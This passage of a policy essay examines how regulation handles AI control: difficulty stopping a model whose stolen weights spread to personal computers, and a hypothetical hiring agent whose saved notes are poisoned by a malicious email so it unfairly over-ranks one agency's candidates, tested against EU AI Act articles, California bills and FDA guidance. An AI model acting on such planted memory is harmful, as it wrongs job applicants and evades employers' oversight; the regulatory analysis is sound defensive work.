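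Stopping inference is fairly simple if a model runs only in known data centres, but if copies have spread to personal computers, finding them all may be impossible. Barnett and colleagues mention a last resort to look into, shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but they don't know whether it would work. This is a strong argument for protecting weights from theft before a dangerous model exists, since neither a training limit nor a switch in the developer's data centre can affect a stolen copy.

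### A test case: fixed weights and contaminated memory

Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants. The agent's weights are fixed, but it keeps notes between sessions. A malicious email has caused it to save a note that candidates from a certain recruitment agency have already passed their background checks, and it now ranks them too highly. Assume that the postponed EU rules have taken effect.

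| Rule | What it acts on | Would it require the company to clear the memory? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Actions and outputs | No. Staff could stop the agent and correct its rankings, but the note would still be there when it restarted |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, feedback loops and attacks | Possibly, though another effective remedy might be enough |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | Changes since the assessment | No, but the agent might need a new assessment |
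| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training and running models | No |
| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No, unless the developer's framework promised it |
| A limit on training | Changes to weights | No |

Article 15 offers the best argument for clearing the memory. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and calls for measures to detect, respond to and resolve attacks. Its list of attacks includes poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, but not poisoned memory. However, the list is only a minimum, and the malicious email could itself count as such an input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in these provisions but concludes that they demand resilience against disruptions to performance, which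 an agent that makes the same mistake after every restart arguably lacks.

The feedback-loop rule might apply too, if an agent with fixed weights can "continue to learn". Recital 128's description of learning doesn't mention weights, and an agent that ranks people differently because of its notes has adapted how it does its job. A provider could reply that the notes are only data and that the algorithm hasn't changed. Counting the agent's use of notes as learning seems the better reading, because its old outputs become its new inputs whether they pass through weights or a text file.

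Even on that reading, Article 15 concerns how the provider designs the system and doesn't require the employer to delete a particular note. A regulator could be more specific. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office can order "the necessary measures" when it finds a breach, which could presumably include purging the memory and checking for copies. Its power mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others.

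Article 43(4) might encourage a clean-up of contaminated memory without requiring one. If that memory has taken the agent outside what its provider assessed, removing every trace of it would bring the agent back within those limits, probably at less cost than a new assessment.

A medical agent with the same problem would fit awkwardly into the FDA's categories. Its weights are fixed, but its behaviour changes with use, so it isn't "locked" under the 2019 definition unless the FDA treats its notes as part of the input. The guidance on change control plans mostly concerns changes to the AI model, which here stays the same. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes an FDA paper on generative AI that discusses testing the final device as configured for real use, not just the underlying model. Such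 a test could cover the agent's memory, but it would have to be repeated as the memory changed.

A rule would also need to specify who must do the cleaning. Wilf-Townsend describes an insurance agent whose everyday use of an AI tool unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but may understand it far less than the companies that built the model and the tool. With the hiring agent, the employer may be the only one who can see the notes, while the provider is more likely to know where copies end up. If only one of them had the duty, some copies could easily remain.
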